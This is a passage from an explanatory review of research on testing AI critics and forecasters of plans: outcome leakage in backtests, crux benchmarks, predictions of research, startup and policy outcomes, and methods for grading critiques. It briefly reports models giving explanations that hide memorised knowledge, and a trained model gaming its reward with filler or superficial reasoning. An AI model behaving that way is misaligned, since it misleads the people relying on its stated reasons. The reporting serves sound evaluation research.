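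Experts can also guess how a rejected plan would have turned out. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such guesses for patients whose recovery nobody could observe, and evaluates these patients separately from those with known outcomes. The same separation makes sense for plans, because an expert's guess about a rejected plan is just another opinion. The paper also mentions a third approach, which uses differences between decision-makers. A lenient panel funds some plans that a strict one would reject, and their results show how such plans turn out. This approach can't cover the worst plans, because even the most lenient panel won't fund them.

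### When the critic may already know the ending

Testing AI critics on old plans avoids waiting years for outcomes, but it risks leakage. Researchers could ask a model for the weaknesses of a city's 2019 transport plan and compare its answer with what happened by 2022. If the model was trained on text about what happened, it can easily seem perceptive.

Paleka and colleagues describe several ways in which outcomes leak into such tests of AI forecasters:

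- *The choice of questions.* Someone in 2021 could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If a test in 2025 includes the question with a known answer, the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. The remedy is to use only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the time of the test.
- *Search engines.* A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. An archive with reliable dates prevents some of this, but a modern search engine still ranks old pages using what people found important later.
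- *Training dates.* GPT-4o's official knowledge ended in October 2023. When a prompt gave the date as November, it described a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that took place on 15 November. It might have guessed the date, since people were already discussing a visit. A gap of a few months after the stated date is a sensible precaution, and outcomes that came after the model's release are safer still.

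Telling a model to ignore what it knows is not enough to stop it from using that knowledge. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models did better on questions whose answers could have been in their training data than on later ones, and the instruction removed only 48% of this advantage. Yet about 98% of their written explanations referred to nothing after that cutoff, so a researcher who finds no mention of the outcome in an AI critique of an old plan cannot conclude that the model didn't know it.

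A model's partial memory of the outcome can distort its score almost as much as a clear one. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as a shift from the forecast a model would have made without it towards the true result. If a model without leakage would have given a 40% chance to something that happened, its Brier score would have been 0.36, where 0 is perfect. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, lowers the score to 0.09, which is three quarters of the possible improvement.

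Researchers often look for leakage by checking whether a model scores better on events from before its training ended. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions settled after their training, so the models could not have memorised the answers, and four still did better on the older of these questions. This can happen without any leakage, because a model's information is most current just after its training ends and becomes outdated over time. The same effect may explain some of the advantage that Li and colleagues attribute to leakage, since they also compared older questions with newer ones.

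To separate the effect of up-to-date background knowledge from that of memorised outcomes, a researcher needs a comparison. One option is to compare the model's errors before and after its training date. Background knowledge should fade gradually, while memorised outcomes stop at that date, so a sudden jump in errors there suggests that outcomes leaked into the training data. Another option is to compare the model with one whose training ended before all the outcomes, provided that the second model's background knowledge ages in the same way.

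Zhang and Stadie calculate that leakage does the most damage when the outcome surprised people and the training data covered it well. Famous failures are therefore poor test cases for critics of plans, and a little-known plan, such as an obscure council's bus timetable, is a fairer test. A model that warns that a notorious railway will go over budget may only be repeating news coverage from its training data.

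### Testing the critic before the plan ends

Some questions about a plan can be answered long before its outcome is known. For example, a critic might claim that the free-bus pilot depends on whether the rush-hour buses have room. Forecasters call a decisive question like this a *crux*. The city could count passengers next week. If the count changed nobody's forecast for the pilot, the forecasters evidently did not think the question was decisive.

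Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, ran this kind of test on 293 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on world events and the prices serve as probabilities. Each of eight AI models received up to ten news articles per question and had to name a smaller question whose answer would arrive within a given 30-day period and change the forecast. Dai and colleagues then compared the average market price in the 24 hours before the answer arrived with the average in the 24 hours after. If the probability moved from p to p′, the score in bits was

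p′ log₂(p′ ÷ p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′) ÷ (1 − p))

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, equivalent to a single move from 50% to about 57%. Picking a moment at random averaged 0.007 bits, equivalent to a move from 50% to 55%. The largest move in each period, which nobody could have identified in advance, averaged 0.129 bits, equivalent to a move from 50% to 71%. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing.

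Small differences in how a question was worded had large effects. For a market on whether anyone would return the jewels stolen from the Louvre, one model asked whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. Another model asked whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, when traders had already reacted to the arrests, and moved the market by only 0.002 bits.

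A market can move because of unrelated news on the same day, so Dai and colleagues also gave the answers to three other AI models and asked them to forecast the original events. The answers to Opus 4.6's questions improved the models' average Brier score from 0.198 to 0.176, so the questions carried some information about the outcome. But each question received only one of its possible answers, and nobody saw how the market would have reacted to the other. The score therefore measures a model's questions only as a group.

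Most plans have no betting market, but before counting any passengers, a council could ask a few forecasters how likely the pilot is to succeed if the buses have room and how likely if they are full. If the forecasters say 60% and 15%, they consider the critic's point about capacity decisive. If a point about the dates on the posters only moves their estimate from 41% to 39%, they think it matters little. This takes an afternoon and covers both full buses and buses with room, but it measures only what the forecasters believe, and they may all be wrong about how commuters behave.

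The questions a model lists as decisive may also not be the ones on which its forecasts differ. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 59 games from an American college basketball tournament. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote nine separate forecasts for each game from a set of scouting reports. It then compared pairs of forecasts to find factual questions that the two answered differently and that could have changed the conclusion. Separately, it predicted those questions from the same scouting reports, without seeing any forecast.

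Another program grouped the questions with the same meaning. Only 13.4% of the groups contained both a predicted question and one from the forecasts. If the two lists had been random halves of a single list, the figure would have been 39.2%. For one game, the model predicted that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts differed on points such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match.

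The pattern was similar for 15 events on the forecasting site Metaculus, where 39.9% of groups were shared, compared with 70.9% for a random split. For these events, the model predicting the questions had not seen the web pages used in the forecasts, which may explain part of the gap. Asking for more specific questions narrowed the basketball gap by about a third. Extracting the questions from one finished forecast worked better than predicting them in advance but still missed many.

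A planner who wants to know what an AI's verdict depends on should therefore ask for the verdict several times and look for where the answers differ. This can still miss a serious weakness. If all nine forecasts for the free-bus pilot assumed that the buses had room, the comparison would not reveal that assumption. Reber and colleagues also counted every question equally, so their results do not show whether the questions the model failed to predict would have changed the forecast much.

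They do not explain how to find the cruxes of a plan, because two critiques, unlike two forecasts, contain no numbers to compare. Each critic could provide one by estimating the probability that the plan will meet its main target.

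## How well do AI judgements of plans match what later happened?

Researchers have compared AI forecasts with later outcomes for machine-learning experiments, startups and policy trials, but the evidence is thin and uneven. A machine-learning experiment produces a score, often within hours, so researchers can collect thousands of results. For a startup, it may take eight years or more to find out whether it has succeeded. These studies include very few plans like the free-bus pilot, which a public body has to pay for, staff and run.

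Most of the studies also score a model's forecast or verdict, so they show whether it can tell which plans will work, but not whether it can say what is wrong with a plan.

### Research ideas before and after the work

Experts are a natural baseline for AI forecasts, but they find it hard to judge research ideas in advance. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one idea for research on language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 24 of the ideas and human researchers had written 19, and other experts had already rated them. Each participant chose some topics, received a random idea from one of them, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

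| Average score out of 10 | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Experts preferred the AI ideas to the human ideas when both were only plans. Reviewers of the finished projects scored the AI projects below the human ones, although that difference could be due to chance. Scores from before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases. For the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was negative, so plans rated more exciting tended to become papers rated less exciting. Part of the mismatch must be noise, because the outcome is itself a set of reviewers' scores, and reviewers often disagree.

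In their written reviews, the first group of experts often assumed that a method would work and rated the idea on that assumption. They almost entirely overlooked missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and whether a method would work elsewhere, all of which reviewers raised once they could see the experiments.

One AI-generated idea won praise for a planned study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with an AI judge, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. A critic could have caught this weakness beforehand by asking how much the speakers would cost. In total, six AI-generated ideas and no human ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, but excluding those six did not change the main result.

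### Predicting which idea works better

Measured results are a firmer test of AI judgements than reviewers' scores. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) had language models predict which of two methods from AI conference papers had performed better on a set of standard tests. They used 1,585 pairs, each with at least one method published after the training cutoff of their main model, GPT-4.1.

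An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the better idea in both orders of presentation. Guessing separately each time would score 25%, but a model with no insight that picked the same idea both times would score 50%.

GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, even with a tool that searched earlier papers, and other leading models of the time scored about the same. After Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 older pairs, it scored 77%.

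Twenty-five researchers also judged 45 difficult pairs from their own fields, with five people voting on each pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs, about what guessing would achieve, and choosing the best expert on each topic with hindsight raises that only to 27. The trained model was right on 29, though with so few pairs its lead may be due to chance.

Publication dates do not rule out leakage completely, so Wen and colleagues repeated the test with 35 ideas that had never appeared online. The ideas came from the earlier project that Si and colleagues built on, and researchers had already carried them out. Excluding ties, there were 33 pairs, each comparing a new idea with a baseline method. The trained model was right on 21 of them, or 63.6%. Random guessing would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. It would be weaker still if either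 the new ideas or the baselines won most of the pairs, because always picking that side might then do as well.

Training on past results also helps much smaller models, but the benefit may not extend to new subjects. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) draws 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores. Under the same both-orders rule, training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from about 20% to 77.1%. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without such training.

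However, the training and test pairs came from the same leaderboards, so the small model could have learned which kinds of method tend to win on each. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. A council could not rely on a model trained this way unless somebody had recorded the results of many similar plans.

### Predicting the size of an effect

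A planner usually needs to know whether a change will help and by how much. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three AI models propose and carry out changes to solutions for eight past machine-learning competitions. One change added a second prediction model and averaged the two sets of predictions. Five current models then read each idea and its code and predicted the new score.

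Across 269 ideas, the predictions of Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, shared 49% of their variation with the real results, compared with 13% for Kimi K3, the worst. Opus 5.5 was right about whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas, and Kimi K3 was right for 69%.

These figures may overstate the models' ability. Half of the prompts asked for a change that would make the score worse, so a model could correctly predict the direction of many changes by recognising a poor suggestion, although many changes had the opposite effect to the one requested. Nearly all real plans aim to improve something, which probably makes them harder to tell apart.

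All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations. Accuracy depended heavily on the task. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for 94% of the variation in results on a task about detecting toxic comments, but only 39% on one about identifying dog breeds. A good record on one kind of plan is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge another kind.

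Machine-learning experiments are also unusually easy to use for outcome checks, because their results depend little on who runs them. When two models each implemented the same 66 ideas, their results differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation for 58 of the ideas. By contrast, two bus companies given the same free-bus plan could run very different services.

Records of earlier experiments may matter more than the choice of model. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,653 results from nine research settings and asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the gain from changes it had not seen. They scored how well its predictions ranked the changes, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. In the five settings where they supplied earlier results from the same setting, the average score rose from 0.51 to 0.77. Two simple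 statistical methods that used the same records averaged 0.56 and 0.60, slightly better than Opus 5 without the records.

In one of these settings, the researchers compared 13 language models. The models scored between −0.36 and 0.62 without records and between 0.64 and 0.90 with them, so the weakest model with records scored higher than the strongest without them. Raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum improved the score only from 0.61 to 0.65.

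Records from other settings helped less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73, and they sometimes led the statistical methods to wrong predictions. One method predicted that a variant of a training algorithm called Muon would help because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But the system already used Muon, and the change made it worse, as Opus 5 had predicted even without records. A city with very low fares could make the same mistake by expecting free fares to work as they did elsewhere.

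If this result holds for other plans, a funder could improve AI forecasts by recording how its past projects turned out. That would also cost far less than producing these records, which took 172,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

### Predicting investors or predicting firms

A model that judges business plans may be predicting whether someone will fund the business or whether the business will succeed. Katcharovski and Maxwell (2025) studied funding in *Predicting Business Angel Early-Stage Decision Making Using AI*. They had language models grade 600 pitches from the American television show *Shark Tank* on eight factors, such as market size and the founder's experience, then trained a program to predict from the grades whether the investors would make a deal. The program was 85.0% accurate. A program like this learns to predict what investors will choose, including any mistakes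 they tend to make.

The eight factors came from a checklist that human assessors in Canada had used for decades. Katcharovski and Maxwell cite an earlier study that followed 561 ventures for five years after such an assessment and found that the factors predicted success with 80.9% accuracy. The study tested the factors against market outcomes, but the accuracy figure means little without the share of ventures that failed, because predicting failure every time might have been more accurate.

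The business study best protected against leakage also tested predictions of funding. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) used 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public can pay for products before they exist. Models and people read the same anonymised summaries of about 500 words and predicted which projects would raise the most. The researchers published the forecasts before the results were known.

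The best of 19 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put 79% of the pairs of projects in the right order. The best of three investors with business-school training was right on 67%, and the combined judgement of 346 managers was right on 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers identified the best model and the best investor only after seeing the results, and the gap between them could be due to chance (p = 0.063).

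The managers did much better when the measure gave more weight to the largest successes. Their five favourite projects raised 85% as much as the five that raised the most, compared with 50% for the best investor's favourites. The managers had mostly made mistakes in ranking mediocre projects against one another, which would cost a funder little.

The money raised still reflects only what backers thought of the pitch. A gadget can raise half a million dollars and never work.

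### Startup success depends on the base rate

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested how well nine models could predict which startups would become very large. The models read the anonymised education and job histories of 9,000 founders, mostly from the United States. A founder counted as successful if their company was sold or listed on a stock exchange at a value above $500 million, or if it raised more than $500 million. The models saw no business plans, so the test measures how well they judge founders.

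About 1.9% of startups at this stage succeed by that definition. The rate is 3.2% for companies backed by the startup programme Y Combinator and 5.6% for those backed by leading venture capital firms. But 9% of the founders in the test had succeeded, so the models' scores should be compared with the 9% precision that picking founders at random would give.

The model's expected precision in the real market can be calculated from the share of successes it picks (h), the share of failures it picks (f) and the share of all startups that succeed (s).

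precision = hs ÷ (hs + f(1 − s))

The table applies this formula to three of the models, assuming that h and f would stay the same.

| Model | Successes found | Precision when 9% succeed | Expected precision when 1.9% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.0% | 59.1% | about 22% |
| GPT-4o | 16.2% | 29.1% | about 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.1% | 12.6% | about 3% |

GPT-4o would still do slightly better than the leading firms, but about 13 of every 14 founders it picked would not succeed. DeepSeek-V3's picks would succeed more often, but it would miss 97 of every 100 founders who succeed. The comparison with investors also favours the models, because a model can pick any founder, while a firm has to find founders and persuade them to accept its money.

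Some leakage is likely too. A model with web search identified 15% of a sample of successful founders from their anonymised histories, compared with 1.3% for a model without search. The histories also included each startup's industry, so removing names could not stop a model from using any knowledge of which industries produced the decade's largest companies.

### When the plan contains the future

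*From Ideas to Actions* (Qu, 2026) tested an AI system that evaluates business proposals. The system summarised each company's business model from a description, checked the size of its market and its defences against competitors, and combined the two checks with a fixed rule. On a fresh sample of 198 AI-related companies, it recommended 51, of which 27 (53%) had succeeded, compared with 24% for picking at random.

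Qu had deliberately included many successful companies. In the wider population, only about 9% of the companies with a clear outcome had succeeded. At that rate, the formula gives an expected precision of about 25%, so about three of every four recommendations would be wrong.

The system was supposed to judge each company as if it were just starting, but the descriptions could include the company's current tagline, category labels and website text. Qu found serious hints of the outcome in 4.3% of the benchmark's descriptions, and these hints were 1.8 times as common in descriptions of successful companies as in those of failed ones. After Qu removed the hints, the score on the fresh sample fell from 0.616 to 0.536. This score combines precision with the share of successes found, and a perfect score is 1.

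Deleting the obvious hints does not restore the original plan. A website written after ten years of trading describes the product customers ended up buying, which may differ from what the founders first proposed. Qu accepts that the test cannot reproduce what people knew when the company was founded.

This also makes the comparison with a simpler approach hard to interpret. A language model given only basic details and a one-line tagline scored 0.27 across both of Qu's samples, while the full system scored 0.63. The extra checks may have helped, but the full system also had more text from the present day.

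### Better arguments did not bring better predictions

*DIALECTIC* (Bae, Malberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works more like a critic. It collects facts about a startup, writes arguments for and against investing, criticises each argument and keeps the most convincing. It decides whether to invest by comparing the quality scores of the arguments on each side. These scores can be used to test whether stronger arguments go with better outcomes.

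The data covered 259 startups that venture capital firms had considered in 2021. A startup counted as successful if it later raised a larger round of funding, as 25% did, so the outcome again depended partly on investors' decisions. On the 130 startups that Bae and colleagues had not used to tune the system, the system scored 0.24 on a measure that averages precision over every possible cutoff. A random ordering would score about 0.25, so the argument scores were no better than chance at predicting which of these startups would succeed.

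On the other 129 startups, more rounds of criticism and revision kept raising the argument scores, but the predictions got worse after the second round. Bae and colleagues suggest that the later rounds made the arguments repetitive or off-topic. The system used GPT-5 mini, a small model, and a stronger one might judge arguments better.

Bae and colleagues report that the system matched the precision of real investors. But the investors had backed only six of the 259 startups, and two of the six succeeded. That record is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 10% and 70%, so matching it is weak evidence that the system picks startups as well as investors do.

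### Policies whose results models may already know

The policy evidence covers the questions closest to those a council would ask. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026), four models answered questions about 40 published findings, such as whether expanding public health insurance increases the use of health care. The findings are prominent, so they were probably in the models' training data. The test therefore measures whether a model can recall or work out a known result, which should be easier than forecasting a new one.

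On the harder questions, a model had to say whether a policy had increased an outcome, decreased it or made no significant difference. Guessing would score 33%, and the models averaged 69.3%. Overall, they were about as accurate on surprising findings (69.0%) as on obvious ones (68.2%). But asking the models to think step by step improved their accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on obvious findings and only 13.8 points on surprising ones.

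Most of the models still got some surprising findings wrong. One well-known study found that fining parents for collecting their children late from day care made more of them late, because they came to see the fine as a price. The models got this finding right only 39% of the time. Taking the majority of ten answers raised accuracy on surprising findings only from 69.0% to 71.9%, because the models tended to repeat the same mistake.

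The models were also easily swayed. When the prompt included an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect, accuracy on the harder questions dropped from 72.0% to 34.2%, about the same as guessing. Plans often contain similar claims about what experts believe. If the free-bus plan includes a claim that experts expect no extra crowding, a model may accept it, even though that claim needs checking the most.

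### Forecasting new policy trials

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested how well six AI models could predict the results of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials. Economists often register a description of a trial before they run it. Vivalt gave these descriptions to the models and compared their forecasts with 1,459 results from 36 papers, all released after the relevant model's training cutoff.

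Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations, the typical spread of an outcome among the people in a study. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, had a median error of 0.053 on the 862 results it could be tested on. If people's weekly car trips had a standard deviation of five, that would be an error of about a quarter of a trip. Predicting the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. On squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.021, compared with 0.035 for the average effect and 0.040 for always predicting no effect.

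The models also gave a useful indication of when they might be wrong. Each gave ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models they did so 75% to 83% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors. A council could use the ranges to decide what to test before launch. If a model gives a narrow range for extra passengers but a wide one for car trips, it would make sense to spend the research budget on car trips.

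These trials were probably easier to forecast than most plans. Vivalt chose studies with detailed descriptions, and forecasts tended to have smaller errors when the descriptions were longer. Of the 14,103 questions that AI models drew from the descriptions, only about one in ten had a closely matching published result and passed the other checks. The sample also leaves out trials that nobody finished or wrote up.

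The forecasts also concern a policy's effects once it is in place. A model could predict exactly how free fares affect car trips and still overlook that the city cannot hire enough drivers.

### The right forecast for the wrong reason

Suppose a critic gives the free-bus pilot a 20% chance of success because the publicity is in only one language, and the pilot then fails because the buses are full. The critic's Brier score is 0.04, which is close to perfect, even though the critic named the wrong weakness.

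Mule and colleagues showed that this can happen with AI forecasts. They trained several versions of a small model to give reasons before choosing between two ideas, but rewarded them only for choosing correctly and using the right format. One version stopped giving reasons partway through training. When they penalised short answers, it repeated the same few sentences before choosing, yet it was right 72.7% of the time.

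Two other versions were equally accurate, at 71.35%, although one gave coherent arguments and the other often gave superficial ones. One superficial argument was that an idea was better because it was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates.

None of the studies above checked criticisms written before a plan began, one by one, against the recorded causes of failure. Some research on clinical trials comes closer, because it separates the ways a trial can fail. *Developing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Using One Million Clinical Trials* (2025) tested whether general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, could predict from a trial's protocol whether researchers would complete the trial or stop it early, and why they would stop it. The models scored 50–55% on whether the trial would be completed and 15–20% on the reason for stopping, both close to chance.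 Newer models may do better.

Models trained for the task can recognise some kinds of failure. *ClinicalReTrial* (2026) describes separate predictors for trials that recruited too few patients, caused harm or tested a treatment that didn't work. They detected between 69.5% and 74.0% of these failures. But each was trained to distinguish one kind of failure from success, which may be easier than distinguishing one kind of failure from another.

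*A novel language model for predicting serious adverse event results* (2025) used data from 22,107 trials to predict, from a trial's registration, whether treated patients would have serious medical problems more often than the comparison group. Given one trial where they did and one where they didn't, its best model would assign the higher risk to the right trial 77.6% of the time.

These predictions use broad categories, so they give the planner little to act on. The planner cannot tell from "too few patients" whether the clinic was too far away or the entry rules were too strict. A written criticism could specify which, but to check it, somebody would have to record the cause of failure in the same detail.

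A study of written criticisms would also need to allow for lucky matches, because a criticism like "too few staff" fits many failures. Suppose 30 plans fail, and a critic's advance criticisms include the recorded cause for 18 of them. The researcher could pair each critique with the recorded cause of another plan's failure, chosen at random, and count the matches again. If 13 still match, only about five of the original 18 matches reflect anything the critic noticed in the particular plan.

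## How is a critique itself assessed as an argument?

A council can examine a critique's reasoning immediately, but it cannot wait a year to learn whether the warnings come true. Two councillors who disagree about free buses may still agree that "the rush-hour buses are full" is a serious objection and that "some people have doubts" is not. A critique of a critique relies on this kind of agreement. The grader judges whether the critic's claims are sound and how seriously they count against the plan, without deciding whether the plan is good.

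*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defends this approach with examples from philosophy. The paper calls a question conceptual if nobody can look up the answer and no accepted method would settle it, but people can still make progress by arguing. Few of the big philosophical debates have ever ended, yet both sides often recognise the same arguments as important. For example, supporters and opponents of utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on overall welfare, can agree that an objection about infinite amounts of welfare is almost irrelevant if the theory's defender has only claimed that it works in finite cases.

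Two critiques can also reach the same conclusion and deserve opposite grades. One text in the dataset tries to derive a moral duty from plain facts. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Two critiques object that one of the premises already contains an "ought", so the argument doesn't start from plain facts. The first identifies this as the premise about what Aunt Dahlia believes, which is a mistake because that premise only reports her opinion. Three raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. The second identifies it as the premise that all her beliefs are true, which does endorse her moral opinions, and the same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

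### Counting true claims

An early automated method, MetaCritique, used GPT-4 to measure the precision and coverage of a critique. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, tested it on critiques of answers that AI models had given to questions in areas such as reasoning and summarising. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes its own answer to the question and its own critique of the model's answer, to serve as references.
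2. It splits the reference critique and the critique under test into the smallest claims that make sense on their own.
3. It checks whether each claim in the critique under test is true. The share of true claims is the precision.
4. It checks whether the critique under test states or implies each claim in the reference critique. The share it covers is the recall.

A single score, called F1, combines the two:

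F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On 300 critiques, MetaCritique's scores correlated with human annotators' scores at 0.84 for critiques written by people and 0.89 for those written by AI. When GPT-4 simply rated each critique from 1 to 7, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.39. But the annotators had followed MetaCritique's procedure, using the same GPT-4 references. The high correlations therefore show that GPT-4 could carry out the procedure about as people would, but not whether the procedure identifies good critiques.

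The reference critique is the main obstacle to using this method on plans. Of the five critics that Sun and colleagues ranked, humans had the highest precision, at 83%, but came fourth on F1 because they left out many of GPT-4's points. Planning tasks have several good answers, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that recall does not suit such tasks because nobody could collect every useful suggestion.

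MetaCritique also gives every claim the same weight. In the free-bus example, if each criticism counts as one claim, Critic A's F1 is 73% and Critic B's is 40%, even though only B noticed that the buses were full.

### Checking what a criticism assumes

A criticism can be wrong because of something the critic never wrote down. Suppose a critic says, "The rush-hour buses are already full, so the pilot won't cut car trips." For the conclusion to follow, several other things have to be true:

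| Premise | Stated? | Where a grader could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The rush-hour buses are full | Yes | The bus company's passenger counts |
| The plan pays for no extra buses or drivers | No | The plan |
| Most of the drivers who might switch travel at rush hour | No | A survey of drivers |
| If these drivers cannot board, they will keep driving | No | Experience in other cities, or the pilot itself |

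*ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of reconstruction for reviews of machine-learning papers. A language model writes out the stated and unstated premises behind a criticism and translates them into logical formulas. A separate program then tests whether the conclusion follows. If it does, the model translates the formulas back into English and checks that they match what the reviewer meant. If either check fails, the model tries again, up to ten times.

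With the checks, the conclusion followed from the premises in every reconstruction, up from 89.5% without them. The average score human graders gave for faithfulness to the original rose from 2.91 to 4.47 out of 5. In one failure without the checks, a reviewer had suggested that the researchers could have tried a cheaper method, and the model turned this into a claim that they should have.

Fifteen graduate students then spent 244 hours checking the premises and other review comments on 40 papers. They scored how true each premise was from 1 to 5, choosing whether to rely on the paper, a work it cited or their own knowledge. Ryu and colleagues call a weakness "misinformed" if it is incorrect or rests on an incorrect premise, and found that 15.2% of the stated weaknesses were misinformed. This is between the error rates of the top-rated (about 8%) and lowest-rated (about 21%) human reviewers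 in the *Nature*-family study.

*Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure for NeurIPS 2021. The reviewed papers clearly refuted 18.2% of the reviewers' concrete claims, meaning those a reader could check against the paper. A language model judged this from the final versions of the papers, so some of the criticisms may have been correct when the reviewers wrote them.

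Splitting a criticism into premises shows a planner which part to dispute. It also made automated grading more accurate, since language models agreed with the human graders more closely on premises than on whole criticisms. However, under the main version of the rule for combining premises, one false premise makes the whole argument count as misinformed. If a critic says that the buses are full because the company sold six last year, but it sold none, the criticism fails even though the buses are full.

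The strict rule also magnifies grading mistakes. The arguments in the dataset had about four premises each. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of true premises, and these mistakes are independent, about 19% of sound four-premise arguments will fail. A critic who states every step would therefore do worse than one who leaves most steps unstated, unless the reconstruction recovers the missing steps.

ReviewScore doesn't measure importance either. In a preliminary exercise, three students also marked down review points for being outside the paper's scope, too minor or unclear. Usually only one of the three objected to a given point on these grounds. Ryu and colleagues wanted criteria that people could agree on, so they dropped these. A correct objection to the dates on the free-bus posters would therefore get the same score as a correct objection to the missing drivers.

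Some criticisms have no premises to check. One reviewer called a paper's findings "somewhat trivial" and gave no reason. The human graders mostly accepted this, while two versions of Claude rejected it and listed what they considered valuable in the findings. The human graders agreed with each other less on such unsupported claims than on arguments with reasons (median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39 versus 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement).

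Only a minority of reviewers' comments seem to be judgements of value. *ReviewMap* (Na and Kim, 2026) used AI models to sort 17,654 comments on papers submitted to ICLR. About 80% assessed the paper against its own claims or the standards of the field, and 17% judged how valuable the contribution was. Value judgements were nearly three times as common among the strengths as among the weaknesses, so most complaints about a paper include something a grader can check. The share of checkable complaints may be lower for plans, because reviewers of plans also have to judge whether the project is worth the money.

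Comments on the same topic can be factual claims or judgements. "Another city tried this in 2019" is a claim that someone can look up, while "this is too unoriginal to fund" is a judgement that needs a reason. Before grading begins, a council could send the factual claims to whoever has the records and ask the critic to justify the judgements.

### Why centrality and strength are multiplied

The dataset that Cooper and colleagues built, now called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), measures how much an objection matters as well as whether it succeeds. Each entry pairs a text that defends a position with a critique of it. The topics include ethics, politics, the philosophy of mind and the risks of AI. Human raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

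- *Centrality:* how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- *Strength:* how far the critique refutes those claims.
- *Correctness:* how much of what the critique says is true.
- *Clarity:* whether a careful reader can work out what the critique means.
- *Dead weight:* how much of the text contributes nothing to the argument.
- *Single issue:* whether the critique sticks to one objection.
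- *Overall:* how good the critique is, all things considered.

The overall score starts from centrality multiplied by strength. The rater then adjusts it for insight, clarity, errors and padding. A perfect refutation in a confused, error-filled critique might get 0.5 instead of 1.

The product of centrality and strength is meant to measure how much the critique should reduce the confidence of someone who found the position convincing. Suppose the free-bus pilot will meet its target if either commuters or shoppers leave their cars at home, and each group has an independent 50% chance of doing so. The pilot then has a 75% chance of success. If a critique proved that commuters would keep driving, that chance would fall to 50%, a loss of one third, so the centrality of the claim about commuters is one third. If the critique only halves the chance that commuters will switch, its strength is 0.5.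 The pilot's chance of success then falls from 75% to 62.5%, a loss of one sixth, which equals one third multiplied by one half.

Multiplying also removes a common source of disagreement between raters. One text in the dataset is an argument for approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. Cooper and colleagues imagine a critic who replies that approval voting fails an extremely important criterion, when the criterion is actually unimportant. One rater might take the target to be the claim that approval voting meets every important criterion, which is central but which the critique does little to refute. Another might take the target to be the claim that approval voting meets this particular criterion, which the critique refutes completely but which hardly matters to the argument. Their separate scores for centrality and strength look like opposites, but both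 raters agree that the critique does little damage, and the product of the scores is low in both cases.

A real critique of the same text shows a milder version of the problem. It describes a voter, Alice, who likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. Voting for both A and B would best express her views. But if she is sure that C will lose and fears that B will beat A, she should vote only for A, so she has to think strategically after all. Four raters scored this critique:

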